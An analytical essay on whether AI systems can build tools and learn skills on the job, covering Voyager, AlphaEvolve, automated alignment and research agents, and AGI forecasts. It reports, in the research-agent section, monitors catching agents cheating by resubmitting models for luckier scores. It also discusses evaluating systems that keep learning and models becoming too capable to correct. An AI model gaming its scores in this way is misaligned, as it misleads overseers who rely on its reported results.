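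Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested versions that lacked the public versions' safeguards against cyberattacks.

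The models had not seen this network before, but their training text presumably included a great deal about computer networks and past attacks, so a large part of each run may have consisted of trying known techniques until one worked. ARC's designers tried to exclude that kind of knowledge, whereas a company hiring someone to test its network would want as much of it as possible. Sol was probably trained on much of the same material and still failed, so that knowledge was not enough. The newer models may have had more of it, or they may have been better at working out which technique to try next and what to do when it failed. The success rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

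## Can AI systems build the tools they lack?

In the maze game with guards, Astra had no route-finding program, so it wrote one. Byrnes thinks an AGI would normally find or build whatever tools it lacked. But a program for one maze is far easier to create than AlphaFold. The table separates four levels of tool use.

| Level | Example | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Using a supplied tool | AlphaFold is installed, and the system enters a sequence | It can follow instructions |
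| Finding a tool | The system searches for a program that predicts structures and picks AlphaFold | It can tell what it lacks and recognise what would supply it |
| Writing a small tool | The system writes a script that turns a laboratory's odd file format into one AlphaFold accepts | It can describe a missing step, build it and check it |
| Inventing a major tool | AlphaFold doesn't exist, and the system spends months creating something like it | It can choose between uncertain approaches, learn from failures and judge when the result is good enough |

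Running an installed program takes hardly any figuring out. Finding one takes a little more, because the system has to notice that it can't do the task well by itself. Choosing a tool also gets harder as the number of tools grows. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) points out that when a harness lists every tool it has, the irrelevant ones take up context and give the model more wrong options to choose from.

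Writing a script is better evidence of figuring things out, but it isn't conclusive. Programmers have published thousands of file-conversion scripts, for example, and a model that has read many of them may write another mostly from skill it already has. Inventing a major tool would be much stronger evidence, because there is no finished example to copy and the months of work involve many decisions that no instructions cover.

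### Writing small tools and keeping them

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent that built up its own tools while playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into better and better equipment. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a program to do it. The harness runs the program and returns any error messages and feedback from the game, such as that the agent needs two more planks. GPT-4 then revises the program, and a second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the harness saves the program in a library with a description of what it does. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task. For each new task, the harness looks up the five saved programs that seem most relevant, and new programs can call old ones.

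Wang and colleagues tested what the library added by putting the agent into a new world with no possessions and giving it four unfamiliar tasks. The table shows the average number of rounds it needed, out of a maximum of 50, and how many of three runs succeeded. AutoGPT, another agent based on GPT-4, failed every run without the library.

| Task | Voyager with its library | Voyager without it | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
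|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | Failed |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |

Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 runs without its library of saved programs, so the library mainly made it faster. The library made more difference to AutoGPT, which suggests that the programs were useful to an agent that hadn't written them. These numbers are rough because each task was run only three times.

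Other parts of the loop mattered more. When Wang and colleagues removed the copy of GPT-4 that judged success, the agent discovered 73 per cent fewer kinds of item. Replacing its chosen tasks with random ones reduced the number by 93 per cent. Voyager chose its own tasks, within the broad aim of discovering as many different things as possible. But people had supplied ready-made commands for actions such as mining and crafting, and GPT-4 had presumably learned a lot about Minecraft from its training text, though it sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which the game didn't have.

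Later agents have done the same in ordinary programming. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model only a command line and asked it to fix faults in real software. After every step, the harness prompted the model to consider whether a new tool would help. One fault involved library catalogue records in a specialised format, so the model wrote a program to display them in readable form. It also wrote an editing tool that, unlike the standard command, warned when the text to be replaced wasn't there.

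On 50 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62 per cent without making tools and 76 per cent with them. When the instructions mentioned tool-making at the start but the harness gave no later reminders, the model made nearly as many tools, 2.9 per problem instead of 3.3, but solved only 64 per cent. The reminders seem to have helped by leading to better tools or by making the model reflect on its work. On the full set of 500 problems, the gain from making tools was smaller, from 70.6 to 75.4 per cent. A much weaker model, GPT-5 Nano, fell from 44 to 14 per cent because it often got stuck in a loop.

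Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each problem, but an Amazon agent described in *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps them. The Amazon agent follows written procedures, and an earlier version wrote new code for the same steps on every request. Now a separate tool-making agent studies the live databases, writes a program for each repeated step, and repairs it until it gives the right answers on cases with known solutions. The working agent calls these programs and writes new code only when none fits. By Amazon's own measurement, this cut the median response time by 42 per cent. People wrote the procedures, and the known solutions defined success, so the tool-making agent figured out only how to turn a described step into reliable code.

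### When nobody tests the tool

Agents do much worse when they have to write down a method without testing it. *SkillsBench* (2026) studied "skills", packs of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. One session wrote a pack for a task, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only that pack to help. In all three set-ups, agents did 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points worse with these packs than with none, whereas packs prepared by people improved results by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey, reports a loss of 1.3 points with agent-written packs and a gain of 16.2 with human-prepared ones on the same benchmark. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the human-prepared packs did better in both sets of figures.

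*FinSkillBench* (2026) found something similar in investment work. Apart from one model, agents loaded the packs they had written in 97.7 per cent of attempts, but the packs rarely made their answers more accurate. Repeated revision does not reliably solve the problem. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) cites a small experiment in which an agent's accuracy rose and then fell as it revised its skills four times.

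A better result comes from *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), in which an agent that creates, stores and manages its own skills scored 85.2 per cent on the 47 tasks those skills covered. That figure excludes the tasks for which it had no skill. A growing library also needs upkeep. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) describes a system that merges similar tools and deletes poor ones. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) proposes retesting the agent on earlier jobs after the library changes, to check that it can still do them. Researchers take the same precaution against forgetting when they retrain a model's weights.

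### AlphaEvolve

A model can go well beyond small scripts when it has a reliable automatic test. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves programs through a process loosely modelled on evolution.

Suppose a biologist wanted to use it to predict protein structures. She would supply a complete starting program, which could simply lay every chain out in a straight line. She would also supply a scorer, a program that compares predicted shapes with measured ones and returns a number. The harness shows a language model a fairly successful program, along with a few others as inspiration, and the model proposes changes to the code. The harness makes the changes, runs the new program, and stores it with its score. It can repeat this thousands of times, building on the better programs.

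Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method and 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Google also used the system to speed up the training of the language models that power it. Since nobody had found these programs before, the model can't simply have reproduced them from its training data.

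It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the model. In an experiment reported in *DeltaEvolve* (2026), a system of this kind did about as well as usual when the harness chose good programs but hid their scores from the model. Performance collapsed when the harness showed the scores but chose past programs at random. The scorer therefore helps mainly by determining which programs the model sees, and the model improves on those programs.

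Writing a good scorer can be a large part of the invention. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering unstated constraints and finding scores that led the system to valid solutions. Google's commercial version requires starting code that already works correctly, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. Problems that need experiments by hand are outside the system's scope, because no program can score the candidates.

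### Research with a score to improve

Research agents do more of the work, since they also read the literature and decide which experiments to run. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of language models. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so the results are largely the company's own measurements.

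People chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, and three to five tests for each. Five agents then worked in parallel on one behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would study a survey of earlier work, propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and receive a score. Each test measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed, so a model that improved from 60 to 80 per cent had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if even one test result did not improve.

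For all ten behaviours, the leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further study still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents were improving results on only one test, their method did not work on other tests, so people's choice of several varied tests was an important part of the success.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience of AI safety to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their results.

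Most of the methods were close to published ones. On flattery, 98 per cent of the agents' proposals built on the same earlier approach. In a single trial without the survey of earlier work, the agents closed about 21 per cent of the gap instead of 29. The agents seem to have used existing knowledge skilfully and run many quick trials to find out what works. Monitors also caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents only resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier result.

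### Research without one

Many research questions have no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on such questions can look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Testing agents on them therefore requires judges who know the subject very well.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that had not yet been published, so that researchers who had already worked on those questions could judge the results. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, and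 additional money for computing. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would for a leading conference.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although the agents handled the engineering. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing computers and compiled finished papers, with human help only for a fault in the harness and a few practical matters. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

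Their judgement was much worse. The agent studying personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours after small experiments, and concluded that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. The reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failures. Both agents still had most of their time left and could have started again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

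The harness also let the agents request reviews from a separate copy of the model, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one. It therefore doesn't establish that a model can recognise poor research before it can do good research.

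Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Several members of the core team acknowledge that they had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. To check that the harness hadn't caused Opus's mistakes, the team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. It found more realistic data than Opus had, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made much the same mistakes.

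Both models are now old, and GPT-6 Astra has since done far better than either on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Those games partly test whether a player explores before settling on a theory, so a newer model might do better at research too. But research lacks the clear signal of success that players get when they win a game.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence is the company's own measurements of how its staff use AI agents. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked.

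Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This figure leaves out failed tasks, and it counts brief corrections and rescues from complete failure alike. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the company excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain, so the figures are little guide to how the agents do on work that has no clear check.

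OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. An intern in this sense doesn't have to choose the problem or decide what would count as solving it. By March 2028, the company hopes to have an "automated AI researcher", which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

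### How near is this to inventing AlphaFold?

AlphaFold's inventors had advantages that many researchers lack. Biologists had posed the problem decades earlier and had published well over 100,000 measured structures to learn from. Since 1994, the regular CASP competition had compared predictions with structures that weren't yet public. A program could therefore score a new method automatically. This makes the problem more like those that AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's agents handle well than like the open questions that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to solve.

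But each trial would take far longer. At 30 minutes each, 150 training runs take about three days on one machine. If each took a week, they would take nearly three years. More machines and smaller trial versions would shorten this, but a system would still need to choose the few ideas worth a full run. Chen and colleagues expect slow trials to hold back their agents on harder problems, and suggest training a model to predict which experiments will work.

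AlphaFold's inventors also had to abandon a successful design. Their first version won CASP in 2018, and they then replaced it with an entirely redesigned system that did far better in 2020. Anthropic's agents sometimes switched to a different training method when it scored better, but both methods were already well known. Kirgis and colleagues' agents never started over, even when their own reviewer kept rejecting the work.

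Current AI systems could probably do most of the programming for such a project and improve a working predictor once someone supplied a good scorer. None of these studies shows a system finding a new design on the scale of AlphaFold, or carrying a project through months of expensive experiments. In the studies by Kirgis and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the longest reported runs lasted about a week.

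A good test of whether an AI system can build a tool it lacks would use a prediction problem that scientists haven't solved, with the measured answers kept private. The system would have to write both the prediction program and the program that scores it. Asking a current model to build a protein predictor would be a weaker test, because DeepMind has published AlphaFold's design and code, and the model's training data probably includes descriptions of both.

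## How does the distinction change what to expect from AI?

An AI that can learn the skills it lacks could become broadly capable much faster than one whose developer has to train it for each kind of work. A mathematical model with invented numbers illustrates how large the difference might be and what it depends on.

Suppose people want AI to do 10,000 kinds of task, from filing a tax return to planning a bridge inspection, and a new system can't do any of them. If its developer can train it on 500 kinds a year, covering them all will take 20 years.

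Now suppose the system can learn one kind of task on the job in two weeks. The developer runs 1,000 copies, gives each a different kind, and then shares what each has learned with all the others. Every round adds 1,000 kinds, so ten rounds, or 20 weeks, cover every kind. According to eWeek's *AI Skeptic Slashes AGI Timeline to 5 Years*, Chollet imagines something similar, with agents that solve a new task, break the solution into reusable parts, and upload these to a library for millions of other agents.

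Changing the assumptions can change both results enormously.

| Change to the model | Developer trains every skill | Copies learn on the job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 20 weeks |
| Each skill carries over to nine other kinds of task | 2 years | 2 weeks |
| Copies forget everything after each round | 20 years | Never finished |
| Copies remember but can't share | 20 years | About 385 years for any one copy |
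| A tenth of the system's skills go out of date each year | Never finished | About 22 weeks |

If each skill carries over to nine others, the system has to learn only 1,000 kinds directly. This assumes that the groups of ten never overlap, so in practice the system would have to learn more than 1,000.

Even partial forgetting limits how many skills the system can have. If it loses a fifth of its existing skills with each new batch, it never has more than 5,000, because at that point each round adds 1,000 skills and removes 1,000. Outdated skills impose a similar limit, because when the system has 5,000 skills, 500 go out of date each year, which is as many as the developer can train.

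Even if copies couldn't share what they learn, the developer could still run 10,000 of them and have a specialist in each kind of task after two weeks. But a job that combined several kinds of task would have to pass from copy to copy.

People who disagree about how fast AI will become general are therefore mostly disagreeing about transfer, retention and sharing. The model's training rate is also an assumption. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) describes how engineers at Mechanize, a company that makes training environments, each spend a week building one environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. If one such week were enough for each kind of task, 200 engineers could cover all 10,000 kinds in about a year. One week is almost certainly not enough, since a lawyer or a restaurant manager can go wrong in hundreds of ways. The model's figure of two weeks to learn a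 task is equally uncertain. If even one kind of task takes two years to learn, because nobody can tell any sooner whether the work was good, then covering everything takes at least two years, however many copies of the AI there are.

### What each route predicts

If skills come from training and carry over poorly to new tasks, a system will be good at whatever its developer had data for and may be bad at much easier things. Reed points out that AI could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being close to practising law, and still lose at noughts and crosses. A system that learns on the job would also be uneven at first, but its weaknesses should shrink wherever it works, so the test is whether they remain a month later.

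Training each skill separately also makes records of specialised work valuable. Their owners, such as hospitals and manufacturers, could demand a high price or refuse to share them. Reed thinks such organisations have far more power than they realise, and that AI companies might take over industries one at a time to get the experience they need. If a system could instead learn from a few weeks of work, old records would matter less, though organisations could still charge to let it into their workplaces.

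Trained skills arrive in batches, when a developer releases a new model. Progress could still speed up abruptly if the developer worked out how to make systems retain and share what they learn, and so switched from the 20-year route to the 20-week one. The closer a system already is to learning on the job, the less the developer might have left to work out.

The two routes also differ in how AI spreads through the economy. A business can buy a trained system that already has the right skills, but a system that learns on the job has to start work before it is fully competent, as a trainee does. Businesses that are slow to adopt such a system would therefore delay its progress as well as its use.

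### The case for slow progress

The most confident case for slow progress is *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay first titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence". It puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well below one in 1,000.

The essay's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. The essay generously assumes that a human professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years of practice in total. By this count, people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar did.

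The essay argues that developers can't make up for this with more data and computing power. It cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that another scale-up of reinforcement learning as large as the one so far would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Hardly any records exist to train on for work such as psychotherapy and private negotiations. The essay also argues that having a skill includes being able to adapt when circumstances change. Some top StarCraft players suspect that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because the few people at its level played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it.

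A ratio of 2,500 matters less for games than for therapy. Many copies of a game can run at once, so 60,000 years of play can be completed quickly, but no developer could arrange 60,000 years of therapy sessions. The comparison also depends on a new system starting each task with as little useful knowledge as AlphaStar had. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than typical players to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games, though it may have practised on similar ones.

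The essay also said that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. That was doubtful even then, because AlphaEvolve had already found its new way to multiply matrices, although it needed a scorer. In September 2026, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* reported that Astra had solved two of the 68 open problems in a mathematics test, with proofs checked by the program Lean. Attempts cost up to $300 each, and extra runs cost more than $220,000. These results contradict the claim about new ideas, but they don't show that the model learns quickly from little experience.

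A milder view is that language models have some fluid intelligence, but much less than their range of skills suggests. Progress would then be quick in fields where developers can simulate the work or grade it automatically, and slow elsewhere. AI systems might become excellent research assistants without replacing senior researchers, who must judge which expensive experiments are worth running. Eventually someone, perhaps with the help of these assistants, would find a method that learns from far less data. Abilities could then rise suddenly, and safety techniques developed for language models might not work on the new systems.

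Reed doubts that a better method would be enough, because for most jobs the data needed doesn't exist. The internet is full of advice about running a company but has few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. He compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code is itself the work. He doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap, since whether a product is good depends on choices that customers haven't yet made.

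His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. He argues that an AI that improved itself in isolation would get better at its tests without getting much better at real work. He cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that an automatic grader had accepted.

This is a strong argument against a superintelligence emerging from a sealed data centre. It is weaker when applied to existing AI companies, which already have customers in many industries and can learn from their feedback. How long that would take is unclear, and Reed gives no estimate.

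### The threshold argument

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 essay, argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Its main analogy is with computers. A machine that meets fairly simple requirements can run any program, given enough time and memory, while one that falls just short can't. The essay argues that people are universal in a similar way, because they can form new concepts for anything from atoms to markets.

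The essay describes language models as having a huge collection of stored methods with blanks to fill in. Given that "vulpnftj" equals −1, a model can add 3 and get 2, although that name probably never appeared in its training data. It has a method for handling variables and puts the new name in the blank. The essay claims that only training can add new methods, so a model can adapt only by using methods it already has.

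A system that relied on stored methods could carry its skills over only to those of the 10,000 tasks that the methods already fitted. Once it could create its own methods, all the remaining tasks would come within reach. But according to the essay, this change probably wouldn't be obvious at first. The new ability might start out weak and have little effect on the system's behavior, so tests would mostly measure its older habits. Safety methods that worked on those habits could then fail as the new ability took over, and developers might not discover this until the system was too capable to correct.

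A commenter who disagreed pointed out that the requirements for a universal computer are extremely low. If the requirements for general intelligence are similarly low, AI may have crossed the threshold decades ago, in which case no jump is still to come. Developers have also built systems that handle logic, strategy games, language and art, which people used to think required general intelligence, without crossing any obvious threshold.

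The commenter asked what the world would look like if there were no threshold. The reply was that people would be worse at generalising, and that animals would do clever things no human could understand. But people could be good at generalising without a threshold, and they might not recognise cleverness they couldn't understand, so neither point is strong evidence that a threshold exists.

A sudden rise in test scores isn't strong evidence that general intelligence is all or nothing. Suppose that winning a game requires ten correct inferences in a row. A system that gets each one right half the time wins about one game in 1,000. At 90 per cent per inference it wins about 35 per cent of games, and at 99 per cent it wins about 90 per cent. Steady improvement at each inference can therefore produce a sudden jump in wins. ARC Prize found that leading models' mastery of its games was almost all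 or nothing, but a pattern within single games isn't evidence that general intelligence follows the same pattern.

### Can automated AI research close the gap?

If AI takes over AI research, the developer could add skills faster than 500 a year. If the rate started at 500 and doubled every year, covering all 10,000 kinds would take about four years and four months instead of 20 years. Automated researchers might also improve transfer or retention, which could save more time.

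The best evidence of such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

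Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check these conclusions properly. In polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this little weight because the polls were informal and one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's progress.

Several forecasters nevertheless moved their forecasts earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for programming. The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened its forecasts only slightly. After METR's report, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher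 from about 2030 to 2027. The group also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

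Even people who took automated research seriously had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A forecast that changes by about three years, largely because of one report, is likely to change again.

The speed-up is consistent with Reed's view, because the index consists of well-defined tasks that are easy to check, and he expects fast progress on those. METR acknowledged that the index may exaggerate real improvement for this reason, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also thought the speed-up might increase as AI took over more of the research. People still direct that work. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR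 as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

A superhuman AI researcher might invent a way to learn any job quickly, so that it wouldn't need data about each one. Reed replies that the researcher could not tell which of two learning methods was better without testing them on varied real problems. It could still compare how well each method learned thousands of simulated jobs, and a large improvement there would probably help with real work too, though how much is unknown.

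### Chollet's changing forecasts

Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, and for years he used this definition to argue that language models were a long way from AGI. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* recounts an interview with Patel in which Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI. He said OpenAI had set progress back five to ten years by drawing money and attention away from other approaches.

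In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 within the test's $10,000 computing limit. Chollet said that it could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison 2024). By August 2025 he had shortened his forecast for AGI from ten years to five. According to eWeek, he did so because new systems had shown real fluid intelligence by adapting while they worked on a problem.

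Chollet's foundation was still cautious in January 2026, when *ARC Prize 2025* said that the reasoning of leading models remained limited by the knowledge they had been trained on. In September, after Astra's results, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast earlier again, according to Pixel Magazine, which relays a report in The Decoder and gives no new date.

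Chollet and the "Frozen skills" essay both regard fast learning as essential to general intelligence, but Chollet has repeatedly shortened his forecast, while the essay almost rules out AGI by 2032. They disagree about how quickly AI systems are becoming good learners. Demis Hassabis also shortened his forecast while believing that something important was missing. In April 2026 he named continual learning as an unsolved problem. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he told an interviewer in October that AGI could be two to three years away, after saying five to ten in December 2025.

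### Which results can each side explain away?

People who think general intelligence requires fast learning can explain a high score by saying that the system had practised on similar tasks. This was a reasonable suspicion about the ARC grid puzzles, for which there was direct evidence, but the same explanation is available for almost any test. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* said that ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 could serve as a clear reminder that AI was not close to AGI. Models have since come close to perfect scores on both, so the tests no longer serve that purpose, though one could still say, as ARC Prize itself does, that they were too narrow.

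Someone who expects a large stock of skills to be enough can explain any failure by saying that nobody has trained the system for that task yet. Someone who believes in a threshold can take slow progress as a sign that AI hasn't reached it and fast progress as a sign that it has. Someone who expects automated research to speed everything up can attribute slow public progress to developers keeping their best models private. METR's estimate of the acceleration gives this last explanation some support, because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

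If developers still have to buy data and build training environments for each new occupation several years from now, skills probably don't transfer well between occupations. If one system learned many unfamiliar jobs from ordinary instructions and feedback, without its developer preparing it for them, the "Frozen skills" essay would be wrong about present methods. A threshold would be more plausible if abilities that developers hadn't trained improved together, across unrelated fields, soon after one identifiable change inside a system. Steady gains in one field after another would make it less plausible.

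### Testing a system that goes on learning

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. If its skills come only from training, a thorough test could in principle show the limits of what it will be able to do. But if the copies in the invented example learn on the job, they would fail all 10,000 tasks on release day and could do them all 20 weeks later, so the whole change would happen between annual reviews.

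A model with fixed weights can also do more after its release than its first tests suggest. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with an Nvidia harness. The two results may come from different sets of games, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But a user can change the harness without the developer's help.

Assessors may also change their view of what a model could do when it was first assessed. In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from automated research, covering the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July.

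Testers could allow for later learning by giving a system several weeks of practice, letting it keep its notes, and testing it again with the best harness available. They could also measure how quickly it learns harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. Testing a single copy would still miss what the others had learned, so a developer would need to test each shared batch of skills before giving it to every copy. The invented model has ten batches, so if each test took a month, testing would take ten months, about twice as long as the learning.
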